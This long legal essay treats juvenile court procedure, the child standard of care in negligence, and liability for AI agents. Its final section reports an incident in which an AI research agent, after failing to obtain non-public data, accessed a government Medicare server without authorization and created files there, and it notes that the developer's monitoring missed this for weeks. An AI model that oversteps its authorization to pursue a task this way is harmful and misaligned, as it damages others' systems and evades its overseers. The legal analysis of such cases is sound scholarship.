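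Justice Harlan agreed that Gerald's hearings had been unfair but wanted a different list of rights. He would have required notice, a lawyer and a written record, and left the right to silence and cross-examination for later. He feared those two would turn juvenile hearings into criminal trials before states had a chance to find gentler substitutes. He also pointed out that, by various estimates, between 26 and 48 percent of the children in juvenile court had not committed a crime. Many had skipped school or were in distress.

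Harlan was right that juvenile courts should have to keep a record, which the majority declined to require. The justices had to work from conflicting memories of what Gerald said because nobody had written it down. But Harlan's list of required procedures would have left out what Mrs. Gault had asked for, that the only witness come to court.

Justice Stewart, the only justice who would have upheld Gerald's commitment, thought the majority had misunderstood what a juvenile court does. He wrote that a criminal court tries to convict and punish, while a juvenile court tries to correct a condition. He warned of a return to the nineteenth century, when New Jersey tried a twelve-year-old named James Guild for murder with all the usual formalities and then hanged him. "It was all very constitutional," Stewart wrote. Guild's case shows that a fair trial does not protect a child from a savage penalty,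 which is a good reason to limit the penalty but not to withhold the trial. Gerald's case also does little to show that juvenile courts are gentler, since the court committed him to an institution for six years over a telephone call.

Justice Black, who voted with the majority, accepted part of Stewart's prediction. He thought the ruling nearly destroyed much of what made juvenile courts distinctive, but he also thought that anyone the state can lock up for six years is entitled to the same rights as an adult.

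### Where the Court stopped

*Gault* left open how strong the evidence had to be. The U.S. Supreme Court's *In re Winship* (1970) concerned a twelve-year-old boy accused of stealing $112 from a woman's pocketbook. New York let its family court judges decide such cases on a preponderance of the evidence. When the boy's lawyer objected that the proof did not remove reasonable doubt, the judge agreed but replied, "Our statute says a preponderance and a preponderance it is." The boy could have spent six years in a training school.

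Justice Brennan, writing for the majority, held that the state must prove a crime beyond a reasonable doubt, whether the accused is an adult or a child. New York's highest court had called the difference between this standard and the weaker one "tenuous", but the trial judge had shown that it could decide a case. Brennan added that the stricter standard would not make hearings slower or more formal, so the state could not claim that it needed the weaker one to treat children kindly.

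The next year, in *McKeiver v. Pennsylvania* (1971), the justices declined to extend the right to a jury trial to juvenile court. Joseph McKeiver, sixteen, was one of 20 or 30 youths who chased three teenagers and took 25 cents from them. The state's evidence was weak, and he asked for a jury. A companion case came from North Carolina, where police had charged Barbara Burrus and about 45 other Black children, aged eleven to fifteen, mostly with blocking traffic during protests over school assignments. The judge refused them juries and closed the hearings to the public.

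The U.S. Supreme Court ruled against all of them, without a majority opinion. Justice Blackmun, writing for four justices, reasoned that *Gault* and *Winship* were meant to ensure accurate fact-finding, which a judge can achieve without a jury. He feared that juries would bring delay and formality and end the hope of an "intimate, informal protective proceeding". Brennan thought an open courtroom could provide some of the protection of a jury, so he voted against McKeiver but for the North Carolina children. Harlan cast the fifth vote against the children because he did not think the Constitution required states to provide criminal juries even for adults.

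A jury protects defendants from officials who may be biased against them, as well as helping to reach accurate verdicts. Black children whom state troopers had arrested at a civil rights protest had clear reason to want that protection. Blackmun's faith in the juvenile court is also hard to reconcile with what the justices had written about it in *Kent* and *Gault*. According to the encyclopedia entry *Mckeiver v. Pennsylvania 403 U.S. 528 (1971)*, he never explained how the system assured fairness. States may still provide juries, and in 2008 the Kansas Supreme Court required them under both the federal and state constitutions, because Kansas had made its juvenile system so much like the adult one.

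*Schall v. Martin* (1984) allowed New York to lock up children before any finding of delinquency. Gregory Martin, fourteen, was accused of helping to hit a boy on the head with a loaded gun and steal his jacket and sneakers. A judge could detain him if there was a "serious risk" that he would commit a crime before his next court date. Justice Rehnquist, writing for six justices, upheld the law as a way to protect both the public and the child. Detention could last no more than 17 days in the most serious cases, and the child got a prompt hearing.

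Rehnquist also reasoned that a child's interest in freedom is weaker than an adult's because children "are always in some form of custody". This resembles the old theory that a child has a right to custody and not to liberty, which Fortas had openly doubted in *Gault*. A curfew set by his parents restricts a boy much less than a cell does. Three years later, in *United States v. Salerno*, the justices upheld the preventive detention of adults under a federal law that covered only certain serious charges and required clear and convincing evidence of danger, while New York's law had neither limit.

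### Why less blame does not justify weaker safeguards

Suppose the police accuse a 14-year-old boy and a 40-year-old man of the same burglary, and neither did it. The boy's immaturity would reduce his blame if he were guilty, but he is innocent, so he needs a lawyer and a chance to question the witnesses as much as the man does. Mitigation is a reason to shorten the punishment of someone who committed a crime, but it doesn't make a court's mistake about who committed it less harmful.

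Lower blame therefore gives no reason for weaker safeguards when the sanction is still a loss of liberty, such as six years of confinement, even if the court calls it treatment. In *Gault*, the U.S. Supreme Court did not object to settling a child's case at an informal conference that leads neither to a finding of delinquency nor to an institution. A court that can only order a boy to apologize and repair a fence can reasonably do without much of the procedure.

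Immaturity can even be a reason for stronger safeguards. Fortas wanted the "greatest care" taken with a confession that a child makes without a lawyer, because fright or fantasy may have produced it. Michigan now makes defendants at *Miller* hearings choose between accepting the prosecution's psychologist and giving up their own. That choice would have troubled Fortas more if the defendants were still fifteen.

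### Children who give up their lawyers

A right to a lawyer does little for a child who signs it away, and many children do. Before *Gault*, Washington already told families that the court would appoint a lawyer if they could not afford one, but about 85 to 90 percent signed a form declining. New York assigned lawyers, called law guardians, to represent children, and lawyers appeared in the great majority of cases. The two places differed in other ways, but it seems unlikely that New York's children understood their rights well enough to explain the difference. In 1967, a presidential commission recommended that courts appoint a lawyer whenever they might use coercion, without waiting for the child or a parent to ask.

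Many states did not follow that advice. The law professor Barry Feld compared six states in *In re Gault Revisited* (1988), using records from the 1980s. About 85 percent or more of the children in California, New York and Pennsylvania had lawyers. In Minnesota, Nebraska and North Dakota, about half or fewer did, twenty years after the Supreme Court granted the right.

Feld also found that children with lawyers tended to receive harsher dispositions, the juvenile court's term for sentences, even when he compared similar charges and records. The lawyers may have harmed their clients, for instance by annoying judges who preferred informality, but it is at least as likely that judges appointed lawyers mainly when they already expected to send the child away. Both explanations are troubling, the second because it means the judge has formed a view of the outcome before the defense begins. Research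 on police warnings found that young children often don't understand the rights they are waiving, so appointing a lawyer automatically is a better remedy than a clearer waiver form.

### Abolishing the separate court

Feld concluded that the exchange had failed. In *Abolish the Juvenile Court* (1997), he argued that states should abolish the court because an agency that combines social welfare and punishment does both badly. A child's need for help is separate from the wrong he has done, and a court that mixes them can justify almost any sentence. Feld proposed trying everyone in criminal court, with a jury and a lawyer, and then reducing young offenders' sentences by a fixed fraction for each age. A fourteen-year-old might serve a quarter to a third of the adult term, and a sixteen-year-old a little over half.

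He developed the sentencing half of this idea in *The Youth Discount*, after *Miller*. A fixed discount has an advantage over a *Miller* hearing because it does not depend on anyone's ability to measure an individual's maturity. It also sets in advance how much weight youth gets, which Justice Kagan's five factors do not.

Its weakness is that when a legislature raises adult penalties, children's sentences rise too, because they are a fraction of the adult ones. Half of a sixty-year minimum is still thirty years. In *Leaving Bad Enough Alone* (1993), Irene Merker Rosenberg argued against the abolitionists that adult courts protect defendants less well in practice than on paper, and that children would lose more from longer sentences than they would gain in rights. Scott and Steinberg also defend a separate court, arguing that most young offenders will stop offending anyway and that juvenile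 programs do less damage to their schooling and prospects in the meantime.

Children tried in adult court offer some evidence about who is right. Jeffrey Fagan compared fifteen- and sixteen-year-olds accused of robbery or burglary in New York, which handled them in adult court, with similar youths in New Jersey, which kept them in juvenile court. Among those accused of robbery, 76 percent of the New York group and 67 percent of the New Jersey group were later rearrested. There was no clear difference among those accused of burglary. The comparison is useful because the court a boy went to depended mostly on which state he was in, rather than on a prosecutor's opinion of him.

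In Florida, Donna Bishop and colleagues matched 2,738 youths transferred to adult court with the same number who had stayed in juvenile court. In the early follow-up, 30 percent of the transferred youths were rearrested, compared with 19 percent of the others. Prosecutors there chose whom to transfer, so they may have picked youths who were more dangerous in ways the records did not show. A 2016 review by Steven Zane and colleagues combined nine studies and found no significant average effect, though results varied widely. Transfer probably does not deter young people from reoffending, and in some places it seems to make them more likely to reoffend.

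This counts against transfer as states have practiced it, but less against Feld, who wanted shorter sentences and separate institutions for the young. It also gives more weight to the decision in *Kent*, which now covers far fewer transfers. *Kent* requires a hearing only when a judge decides on the transfer, and since the 1970s many legislatures have sent certain ages and charges straight to adult court or left the choice to prosecutors. The Supreme Court did end one abuse in *Breed v. Jones* (1975). A California court had found seventeen-year-old Gary Jones guilty of armed robbery, decided that juvenile treatment would not help him, and sent him to be tried again as an adult. The justices held that this put him on trial twice for the same crime.

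A state can adopt one of Feld's two proposals without the other. It can give children juries and automatically appointed lawyers in juvenile court while keeping that court's shorter sentences, and Kansas has already added the juries. These rights would make hearings slower and more expensive, and some judges would miss the informality. But the informality was meant to benefit children, and a child who would rather talk to the judge without a jury could still choose to.

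## Setting a standard of care for children in negligence law

Criminal and juvenile courts decide what the state may do to a young offender. Anyone he injured can also sue him for money, usually for negligence, which means carelessness that causes harm. In a negligence case, the court must decide how careful the child should have been.

### The reasonable adult and the reasonable child

*The Standard of Care for Children Engaged in Adult Activities* (Bildfell, 2020) lists four things a plaintiff must prove in a negligence case: the defendant owed a duty of care, his conduct fell below the standard of care, the plaintiff suffered damage, and the conduct caused the damage. For an adult, the standard is what a reasonable person would have done in the circumstances. It is objective, so a man with poor judgment can be liable even if he did his best. In the English case of *Vaughan v. Menlove*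 (1837), a farmer's badly built haystack caught fire and burned his neighbor's cottages. The judges refused to consider only whether he had used his own best judgment, because that standard would be as variable as "the length of the foot of each individual".

Courts hold children to a lower standard of care than adults. The American Law Institute publishes summaries of American law called Restatements, which bind a state's courts only if those courts adopt them. Section 283A of the second Restatement of Torts (1965) sets out the reasonable child standard, which compares a child with "a reasonable person of like age, intelligence, and experience under like circumstances". Section 10 of the *Restatement (3d) on Torts* (2010) keeps these three criteria, with two exceptions. A child under five cannot be negligent, and a child doing something dangerous that adults characteristically do must meet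 the adult standard.

In most of the early cases, an injured child was suing, and the defendant argued contributory negligence, meaning that the child's own carelessness had helped cause the injury. Some writers think courts should be stricter when a child has hurt another person. A Pennsylvania court rejected this in 1980, reasoning that children learn to protect themselves early, by instinct, and may take longer to see that they could harm others. Most courts use the same standard whether the child was injured or hurt someone else.

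### What is measured for the particular child

*The Standard of Care Required of Children* (Shulman, 1928) showed that the standard is less personal than it sounds, because courts divide it into two parts. They first consider the particular child's intelligence, knowledge and experience to decide whether the child could have seen and avoided the danger. An unusually bright or experienced child must take more care than others of the same age, and one who claims to be slower than average has to prove it. Courts then compare the child's conduct with that of a careful child of the same abilities, making no allowance for habitual recklessness. The official comment on section 283A similarly excludes judgment from "intelligence", because judgment is the use of a capacity, not the capacity itself.

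This division resembles the one between cognitive capacity and psychosocial maturity, but negligence law weighs the two in nearly the opposite way from *Roper*. It makes full allowance for a boy's poor reasoning but allows for his impulsiveness only to the degree normal at his age, although impulsiveness is a main reason for reducing a young offender's sentence. This rule has a good practical basis, because if a careless disposition excused careless acts, hardly any careless child would be liable. Anyone writing a standard of care for AI agents would also have to choose which of the agents' limitations to allow for.

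The division is hard to maintain for small children, who may understand a danger and still be unable to stop themselves. Binchy (1985), in *The Adult Activities Doctrine in Negligence Law*, notes that some Connecticut courts have therefore considered a young child's capacity for self-control.

Courts also make little allowance for immaturity when a child means to do harm. The Irish Law Reform Commission's *Report on the Liability in Tort of Minors* (1985) explains that once a court finds that a child intended the result, his failure to appreciate how serious the act was does not matter. The commission called this a "significant incongruity". A boy who burns down a barn on purpose may have to pay for it even if he had little idea of its value.

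### A worked example

Suppose a man and a ten-year-old boy each light a bonfire near a neighbor's barn in dry weather. Moving the fire to bare ground would cost $50 in time and trouble, and the loss if the barn burns is $10,000. In 1947 the American judge Learned Hand proposed that someone is careless if he omits a precaution whose cost, *B*, is less than the probability of harm, *P*, multiplied by the size of the loss, *L*. By this test, not moving the fire is careless once the person should see a risk above 0.5 percent ($50 divided by $10,000).

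| Person | Risk he should see | Expected harm | Careless to leave the fire there? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adult | 1 percent | $100 | Yes |
| Ordinary ten-year-old | 0.3 percent | $30 | No |
| Ten-year-old who has learned about grass fires | 0.7 percent | $70 | Yes |

The fire is equally dangerous in each row, but the risk that the court can expect the person to recognize changes. If the boy in the last row understood the danger but enjoyed taking chances, he would still be careless, because his taste for risk doesn't alter the calculation. A court applying the adult standard would treat the ordinary ten-year-old as if he should have seen a 1 percent risk, and he would lose the case.

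Real juries don't do this arithmetic, and nobody could measure a child's foresight to a tenth of a percent. But the example shows that when the allowance for children lets the ordinary ten-year-old win, the neighbor bears the loss of the barn.

### Children under five

In *Nielsen v. Bell* (2016), a case before the Supreme Court of Utah, a boy of four years and nine months threw a toy rubber dolphin at his babysitter. It hit her in an eye that had had a cornea transplant, and she lost all vision in that eye. She sued the boy for negligence. The majority adopted the Restatement's rule that a child under five cannot be negligent. It reasoned that children so young have little foresight or self-control, so they rarely deserve blame and the threat of a lawsuit will not deter them. The justices also saw little use in questioning a child at trial, perhaps years later, about what he had understood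 at four.

About a dozen states instead borrow the thresholds of seven and fourteen from the old infancy rules in criminal law. A dissenting justice in Utah complained that judges had guessed at all such ages. He wrote that psychologists generally find that planning and impulse control begin to develop at about three and that most children have them by eight. He would have exempted children under three and presumed that those from three to seven were incapable of negligence unless an expert showed otherwise. He also pointed out that the majority's rule protects children who sue. Under that rule, a driver going one mile an hour over the limit bears all the blame for hitting a four-year-old who recklessly runs into the road.

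His psychology is better than the majority's, but his remedy depends on an expert reconstructing what one small child could foresee and control some years earlier. Psychologists face the same difficulty at *Miller* hearings. He answered that if the evidence is too weak, the presumption protects the child. But then most of these claims would fail anyway, after both sides had paid for experts, so the flat rule seems preferable.

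### Age without intelligence: *McHale* and *Mullin*

Australian and English judges have put more weight on age alone. In *McHale v Watson* (1966), a twelve-year-old boy threw a sharpened metal rod at a wooden post. It glanced off or missed, and hit a nine-year-old girl in the eye. The High Court of Australia upheld a ruling that he had not been negligent. Justice Kitto reasoned that a child can rely on the limits of foresight and prudence that are normal at his age, but not on being slower or more impulsive than others. According to Binchy, some later Australian judges considered only age, others also considered intelligence and experience, and several were unsure which test to apply.

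England's Court of Appeal followed *McHale* in *Mullin v Richards* (1998). Two fifteen-year-old girls were fencing with plastic rulers in class when one ruler snapped and a fragment blinded one girl in one eye. The trial judge found both girls careless and awarded the injured girl half her damages. The appeal judges overturned the award because an ordinary, careful fifteen-year-old would not have expected a serious injury. Such games were common, and the school had not banned them.

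Age probably mattered more in the Australian case. A man who threw a metal spike with a child standing nearby would have had trouble defending a negligence claim, whereas many adults would also have thought the ruler fight harmless.

In the bonfire example, a test based only on age would treat both ten-year-olds alike. The court would not have to inquire into what each boy knew, but the test would excuse the one who had learned about grass fires and would be unfair to any child well behind his age group. The American standard is fairer to the individual if the evidence about him is good.

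### Boats, snowmobiles and skis

American courts once applied the child's standard to young drivers too. In 1931 New Hampshire's highest court applied it to a licensed seventeen-year-old driver, because a stricter rule would require him "to possess a reason which he did not have". As more teenagers began to drive, courts developed the adult-activities exception, which holds a child to the adult standard when he does something dangerous that adults normally do.

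The leading case is the Supreme Court of Minnesota's *Dellwo v. Pearson* (1961). Jeanette Dellwo and her husband were fishing from a slow-moving boat, trailing 40 to 50 feet of line, when a twelve-year-old boy crossed behind them in a motorboat. His propeller caught her line and pulled it out until the reel struck the side of the boat and broke apart. A piece of it went through her glasses and injured her eye. The jury, instructed to compare the boy with other children, found for him.

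The justices ordered a new trial, partly because the judge had explained causation wrongly, and held that anyone operating a car, airplane or powerboat must meet the adult standard. Justice Loevinger wrote that people who see children playing with a ball can expect some carelessness, but that they cannot know whether a child is driving an approaching vehicle and usually could not protect themselves if they did. He added in a footnote that if young drivers were allowed to take less than ordinary care, old and infirm drivers should be too.

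In *Robinson v. Lindsay* (1979), the Supreme Court of Washington extended the exception to snowmobiles. Billy Anderson, thirteen, was towing other children on an inner tube when the rope caught eleven-year-old Kelly Robinson's thumb and severed it. Doctors reattached the thumb, but she never regained full use of it. Billy had about two years' experience and was going 10 to 20 miles an hour on a machine that could reach 65. He won under the child's standard, but the justices upheld an order for a new trial under the adult standard.

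They also changed the basis for the exception from whether the activity is normally for adults to whether it is inherently dangerous. This would let children "be children", they wrote, while discouraging them from using powerful machines. The change helped the plaintiff, because the defendants had argued in the Washington Court of Appeals' *Robinson v. Lindsay* (1978) that children of all ages drive snowmobiles. That would be a strong argument if the exception covered only adult activities, but it doesn't show that snowmobiling is safe.

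In *Goss v. Allen* (1976), the Supreme Court of New Jersey refused to apply the adult-activity exception to skiing. Steven Allen, seventeen, was skiing downhill for the first time when he lost control on a beginners' slope and hit Jaqueline Goss, who was standing at the bottom taking pictures. The jury found that he had not been negligent. The justices upheld the verdict six to one, because people of all ages ski and the bottom of a beginners' slope was not especially hazardous to others. They thought that driving, motorboating and hunting would normally require adult care.

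The result seems right, but Allen's age may not have been his best defense. An adult novice could also have argued that starting near the bottom of the easiest slope was a sensible way to learn.

### Whether adults do it or whether it is dangerous

Neither test explains the courts' decisions. Many sixteen-year-olds drive legally, so driving is not something only adults do. A test based on danger should cover guns, but courts have repeatedly judged young people who shot someone by the child's standard. In *Purtle v. Shelton* (1971), the Arkansas Supreme Court applied it to a sixteen-year-old deer hunter with a high-powered rifle, because children in the state hunt from an early age. A New Mexico court did the same in 1972 for a sixteen-year-old boy who shot a girl in the head while showing her how to play Russian roulette. Yet a New York court held an eleven-year-old golfer to the adult standard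 after his ball hit another player on the knee.

Forell (1985) concluded in *Reassessing the Negligence Standard of Care for Minors* that the exception was really a rule about motor vehicles. She saw no principled reason to expect adult care of a child with a motorboat but not of one with a gun, and proposed applying the adult standard to any activity likely to cause serious harm if the child does not use mature judgment. Canadian courts have no clear test either, and Bildfell reports that they too mostly consider whether the activity involves a motor.

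Binchy criticizes both the adult-activity test and the dangerous-activity test. Under the first, courts consider whether adults usually do the activity, which doesn't matter to the person it endangers. Under the second, they consider how dangerous the activity is, but that depends on the circumstances. An expert driving through a quiet suburb at five on a summer morning may threaten fewer people than a cyclist speeding down a crowded sidewalk. If courts examined each case to see how dangerous the activity was for that driver, youth and inexperience would make it more dangerous, so the qualities that normally excuse a child would become reasons to hold him to the adult standard.

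Forell's test is still the better of the two, because it is based on the risk to other people and covers guns. But it is vague in borderline cases, and people would argue about whether it covers a fast bicycle or a slingshot. Applying the adult standard to motor vehicles and firearms would cover many of the worst accidents and leave less to argue about.

### Fairness, notice, licensing and insurance

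Justice Schreiber, dissenting in *Goss*, argued for the adult standard because the victim's loss is the same whatever the wrongdoer's age. He would have held everyone aged sixteen or over to that standard in all activities. His argument is powerful, but it applies equally to a victim who loses an eye to a dart thrown by a seven-year-old, so taken alone it is a reason to abolish the child's standard altogether.

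Binchy makes two replies to Loevinger's narrower argument about notice. The first is that road users know some drivers are young and reckless. In Minnesota in 1983, teenagers were 7.4 percent of licensed drivers but accounted for 13.2 percent of crashes. The second is that nobody can guard against a stray shot from a neighbor child's slingshot either. The second reply is stronger, because knowing that teenagers drive badly does not help anyone avoid a particular car.

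Courts also justify holding young drivers to the adult standard on the grounds that a state that lets a sixteen-year-old drive has treated him as competent, and that traffic laws make no exception for the young. But courts apply the adult standard to unlicensed children too. In 1962 an Illinois court applied it to a thirteen-year-old truck driver because the law considered children of that age unfit to drive. Binchy finds it odd to hold a child to a standard because he is thought unable to meet it. Traffic laws are not decisive either, because under the *Restatement (3d) on Torts* a child who breaks a safety law is not negligent if the violation is reasonable in light of his childhood.

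Insurance is the best practical reason for holding minors to the adult standard of care when they drive. A judgment that would ruin a teenager does him much less harm if an insurer pays it, and people seldom sue uninsured minors anyway. The reason is weaker for other activities, because fewer children are insured for them.

Binchy would abandon the exception. He argues that courts rarely need it, because few teenage drivers could credibly claim not to know that roads are dangerous, so most careless ones would be liable under the child's standard. In his view, the New York golfer's real mistake was to swing while someone was in range, a danger an eleven-year-old can understand. If Binchy is right, the exception mainly affects the rare young driver who could not have known better. It seems fair to hold even him liable when insurance covers the accident, since otherwise the person he hit bears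 the loss. Without insurance the case is much closer, and the adults who gave him the vehicle are usually better defendants.

### When parents pay

Unlike employers, who are automatically liable for wrongs their employees commit at work, American parents are not automatically liable for their children's negligence. Most states have statutes that make parents pay for some damage their children cause deliberately, usually up to a fixed limit. Otherwise the injured person must show that the parents themselves were careless. Under the second Restatement, parents must take reasonable care to control a child if they are able to and if they know, or should know, that they need to and have the opportunity. For example, a father who lets his son keep an air rifle is in a weak position if he knows the boy shoots it at passing cars, but he will usually win if the boy has never done anything of the kind.

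Parents can also be liable for giving a child something he cannot safely handle. Several courts have treated letting an unlicensed child drive as negligence in itself, and parents who leave a gun within easy reach may be liable if the child shoots someone. In *Robinson v. Lindsay*, Billy's mother had let him drive Mrs. Lindsay's snowmobile, and both mothers knew that he was going to tow other children. A claim based on those facts would depend on what the mothers should have foreseen, regardless of the standard of care the court applied to Billy, who was thirteen.

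A child who understands less needs more supervision. Dorf on Law's *Training Wheels and Hot Coffee* (2010) discusses a New York ruling that a four-year-old cyclist could be liable for negligence, and points out that the ruling probably helped her parents. A child who cannot take any care needs an adult watching her closely whenever she rides, but parents may reasonably give some freedom to one who can take some.

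Careful parents can still have a child who does serious harm. The Utah babysitter also sued the boy's parents, but conceded that she had no evidence against them. She was looking after him herself when he threw the dolphin. Once the court ruled that he was too young to be negligent, she had no claim left against the family.

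## Deciding who answers for harm done by an AI agent

Someone harmed by an AI agent could end up like the Utah babysitter, who could not recover damages from anyone. The agent has no legal duties, and the company that built it and the person who used it may both have taken reasonable care.

In 2004, the philosopher Andreas Matthias argued that machines that learn create a "responsibility gap." As Krook (2026) explains the argument in *The AI Criminal Mastermind*, we hold manufacturers responsible for their products because they control how the products work. The maker of a machine that learns to act in unforeseeable ways no longer has that control, so society must either ban the machine or accept that nobody is responsible for some of what it does. Krook adds that many people may contribute to a single act, since an agent follows instructions from both its developer and its user and may pass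 work to other agents.

The choice Matthias describes leaves out strict liability, which makes someone pay for harm even if they were careful, as the owner of a pet wolf must. A legislature can use it to ensure that somebody owes the victim compensation. A gap in blame is harder to close, because making a company pay does not show that anyone there did wrong.

### The law in December 2026

Under current law, developers, deployers and users answer for harm done by AI agents. In the United States, most of the rules come from the general law of negligence and defective products. According to Gervais and Nay in *The Phantom Agent*, courts traditionally treated software as information or a service, so a plaintiff had to prove a specific human mistake. This has begun to change. In *Garcia v. Character Technologies* (2025), a mother sued a chatbot company after her fourteen-year-old son killed himself.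 A federal judge in Florida let her design-defect claim go ahead, treating the app as a product for that purpose. The parties settled before trial, so no jury decided whether the design was defective.

Blaming the software has not worked well as a defense. In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), the airline's chatbot gave a passenger wrong information about discounted fares for bereaved travelers. A British Columbia tribunal understood the airline to be arguing that the chatbot was a separate legal entity, responsible for its own actions. The tribunal rejected that argument and ordered the airline to pay the passenger about 800 Canadian dollars.

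Since January 2026, California has barred anyone who developed, modified or used an AI system from arguing in court that the system caused the harm autonomously. They can still raise other defenses, including that nobody could have foreseen the harm. This limits the statute's effect, because the main difficulty with autonomous agents is that people can't foresee what they will do. A developer can therefore make much the same argument without using the word "autonomous". Idaho, North Dakota and Utah deny AI legal personhood, but their statutes don't determine which human should pay.

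The European Union's new Product Liability Directive counts software, including AI, as a product, and covers products that reach the market after December 9, 2026. An injured person must prove a defect, damage and a link between them, but does not have to prove carelessness. Judges can presume a defect if the company withholds evidence or if the technology makes proof excessively difficult. Only individuals can claim, and only for certain losses, such as injury, damaged property or destroyed data. A business that loses money because an agent placed a bad order must rely on other laws. In 2025 the European Commission dropped a separate proposal that would have made negligence claims over AI easier.

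No law in force appears to grade an AI system's own responsibility by its capacities, since none gives it any responsibility to grade.

### The Medicare breach

Early on June 19, 2026, an AI agent that OpenAI was running internally broke into a website that provides statistics on Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs the events from documents tabled in parliament. The agent's task was to research medical spending. It tried and failed to get non-public data from another government body, then found it could run commands on the Medicare server without a password. It read parts of the internal program files, obtained a list of files and created a small test file. OpenAI found no evidence that the agent had reached patients' records.

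OpenAI's security team had recorded the breach by August 12, after a review of billions of past runs. It emailed Services Australia, the agency that runs Medicare, on September 10, and staff first looked at the email about 36 hours later.

The lawyer Blaine Hattie explains in Information Age's *Experts say OpenAI should be charged for Medicare attack* (2026) that an AI agent has no legal personality and so "cannot hold intent or knowledge at all". Prosecutors must prove intent or knowledge against the person or company that deployed the agent, even though a person who knowingly did the same things as the agent would probably have committed a crime.

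Whoever set the task is a poor candidate to answer for the breach. The most relevant offense is unauthorized access to restricted data. *Autonomous AI and unauthorised access*, a note by the law firm Sparke Helmore written before the breach became public, points out that prosecutors must prove that someone intended the access. Asking for research on medical spending does not show that intention.

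OpenAI is the best candidate to answer for the harm. It developed, deployed and used the agent, so there is no dispute about which company in a chain should answer. The agent also lacked the safeguards typical of public models. Toby Walsh, an AI researcher at the University of New South Wales, wants Australia to prosecute, and said OpenAI could have prevented the breach by disconnecting the computer from the internet.

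These facts suggest carelessness, but the offense requires intent. Australia's Criminal Code lets a court infer a company's intent from a culture that encouraged or tolerated lawbreaking. A prosecutor might cite Dana McKay of RMIT University, who said that the models "are programmed to overcome obstacles". But training a model to be persistent falls short of encouraging it to hack a government.

In a civil claim for negligence, carelessness would be enough to establish fault, but the government lost little beyond the cost of investigating. Only individuals can use Australia's new right to sue for serious invasions of privacy, and nobody's personal records seem to have been exposed. Services Australia also shares some responsibility because its server had a flaw that outsiders could exploit. This might reduce any damages it won, but would not excuse OpenAI.

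OpenAI may therefore escape both conviction and damages, although everyone knows its agent did it. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese said an inquiry would consider whether prosecutors could charge the company, according to Broadband Breakfast's *OpenAI's Breach of Australian Health Department Website Prompts Rebuke From Prime Minister* (2026). The Department of the Prime Minister and Cabinet (PM&C) also reviewed the government's response. Its *Rapid Review into Australian Government arrangements for an AI‑driven cyber incident* criticized OpenAI for reporting the breach late and for the way it reported it, and recommended that the government consider mandatory reporting with deadlines. The government accepted all 18 recommendations in November, but EconoTimes' *Australia Accepts 18 AI Review Recommendations on Cyber Risks* (2026) notes that the review creates no new duty.

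Australian ministers are considering a criminal offense of failing to prevent harm, according to Dynamic Business' *Australia could be first to criminalise AI companies that cause harm*. A company would commit it if its model did something harmful and the company had not taken reasonable steps to stop it. Australia has had a similar offense for foreign bribery since 2024. In a case like the Medicare breach, prosecutors would no longer have to show that someone at OpenAI wanted the agent to break in. The dispute would be over whether it was reasonable to run the agent with so few safeguards. A new offense would probably not apply to conduct in June.

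Ed Santow, a professor at the University of Technology Sydney, expects civil penalties to be more useful. He compares them to those in workplace safety law, where unreasonable conduct brings a civil penalty and reckless disregard for safety can be a crime. That division seems sensible, since a minor, careless breach hardly warrants a criminal trial.

### Agency law and legal duties for agents

*Governing AI Agents* (Kolt, 2025) starts from what lawyers and economists know about people who act for others. Kolt imagines a user who tells an AI agent to turn $100,000 into $1 million on a retail website within a few months. The user does not specify which methods are allowed, when the agent must report back, or whether it may delegate part of the job. A human employee would fill in most of these limits from common sense. The Medicare agent's task apparently left similar things open, and the agent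 did not stop at a limit any human researcher would have recognized.

Employers usually control their staff through incentives, monitoring and the threat of legal action. Kolt doubts that these will work well on AI agents, which act at great speed and scale and make decisions that people can't interpret. The Medicare breach supports this doubt about monitoring, since OpenAI took almost two months to notice what its agent had done. Agency law does not apply directly, because an AI agent is not a person who can agree to act for someone else. Kolt's approach is a good guide to what developers should control, but a less complete guide to who should pay.

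An employer is liable for an employee's conduct only if that conduct was itself a legal wrong. O'Keefe (2025), in *Why Give AI Agents Actual Legal Duties?*, points out that this rule makes it hard to hold people liable for AI agents in the same way, because an AI agent has no legal duties and so, strictly speaking, can't break the law. O'Keefe proposes that the law impose legal duties on AI agents without giving them rights. Their users or companies would then be liable when the agents breached those duties.

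A simpler solution is a legal fiction in which the court asks whether a human who did the same thing would have broken the law. O'Keefe's main objection is that AI agents may soon do things that no human can, such as copying themselves or dealing with hundreds of people at once. The fiction also fails for any law written only for AI, since a human could not violate it.

The fiction would work well enough for the Medicare breach, because human hackers do similar things. Real duties would be more useful for conduct with no human equivalent. Under either approach, a person or company would have to pay, because the agent owns nothing, and a threat to sue it would deter nobody. O'Keefe's proposal therefore relies heavily on developers to build agents that refuse to act illegally. *Law-Following AI* contrasts these with "AI henchmen", which would break the law whenever that served their users.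 It argues that law-following agents are particularly needed in government, where immunity rules often protect officials and the state from lawsuits.

### Looking for human fault

*Operational Agency* proposes a way to trace an agent's conduct to the people behind it. In its main example, a user asks an agent for a report on market trends, and the agent creates helpers that copy large amounts of copyrighted material. Nobody can sue the agent or its helpers. The user gave a lawful instruction and could not supervise the copying, and the developer can argue that its product is a general-purpose tool.

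Under the proposal, courts would treat an AI system's pursuit of goals as evidence of intent, its ability to predict outcomes as evidence of foresight, and its safety features as evidence of care. They would then work out how each person and system contributed to the harm, and divide responsibility among the people and companies.

Safety features are the most useful of these, because people choose them. The missing safeguards on the Medicare agent are good evidence of how careful OpenAI was. The agent's pursuit of its goal is a much worse guide to human intent. When the agent couldn't get one government body's data, it turned to another's, but this does not show that anyone at OpenAI wanted a break-in. A court that inferred human intent from the agent's persistence could convict people of something they never meant to happen.

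Gervais and Nay reply that legal intent has never depended only on what was in someone's mind. In *Lucy v. Zehmer* (1954), a man claimed he was joking when he agreed to sell his farm. The court enforced the sale because his words and conduct reasonably conveyed a serious agreement. American statutes also recognize contracts that software makes without human review, and the intent comes from the decision to deploy the software. Courts also convict corporations, even though corporations have no minds. Gervais and Nay would similarly treat an AI agent's conduct as intentional for particular legal purposes and attribute that conduct to the humans or companies the agent acts for.

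This works well for contracts, because a company that sets up software to trade has chosen to accept the deals it makes. It is less convincing for crimes, because choosing to run a research agent, as OpenAI did, is not the same as choosing to break into the Medicare portal. Gervais and Nay also favor targeted use of recklessness and endangerment offenses, which seem to fit better. A company that knows its agents tend to get around obstacles, and gives them internet access anyway, has knowingly taken a risk with other people's computers.

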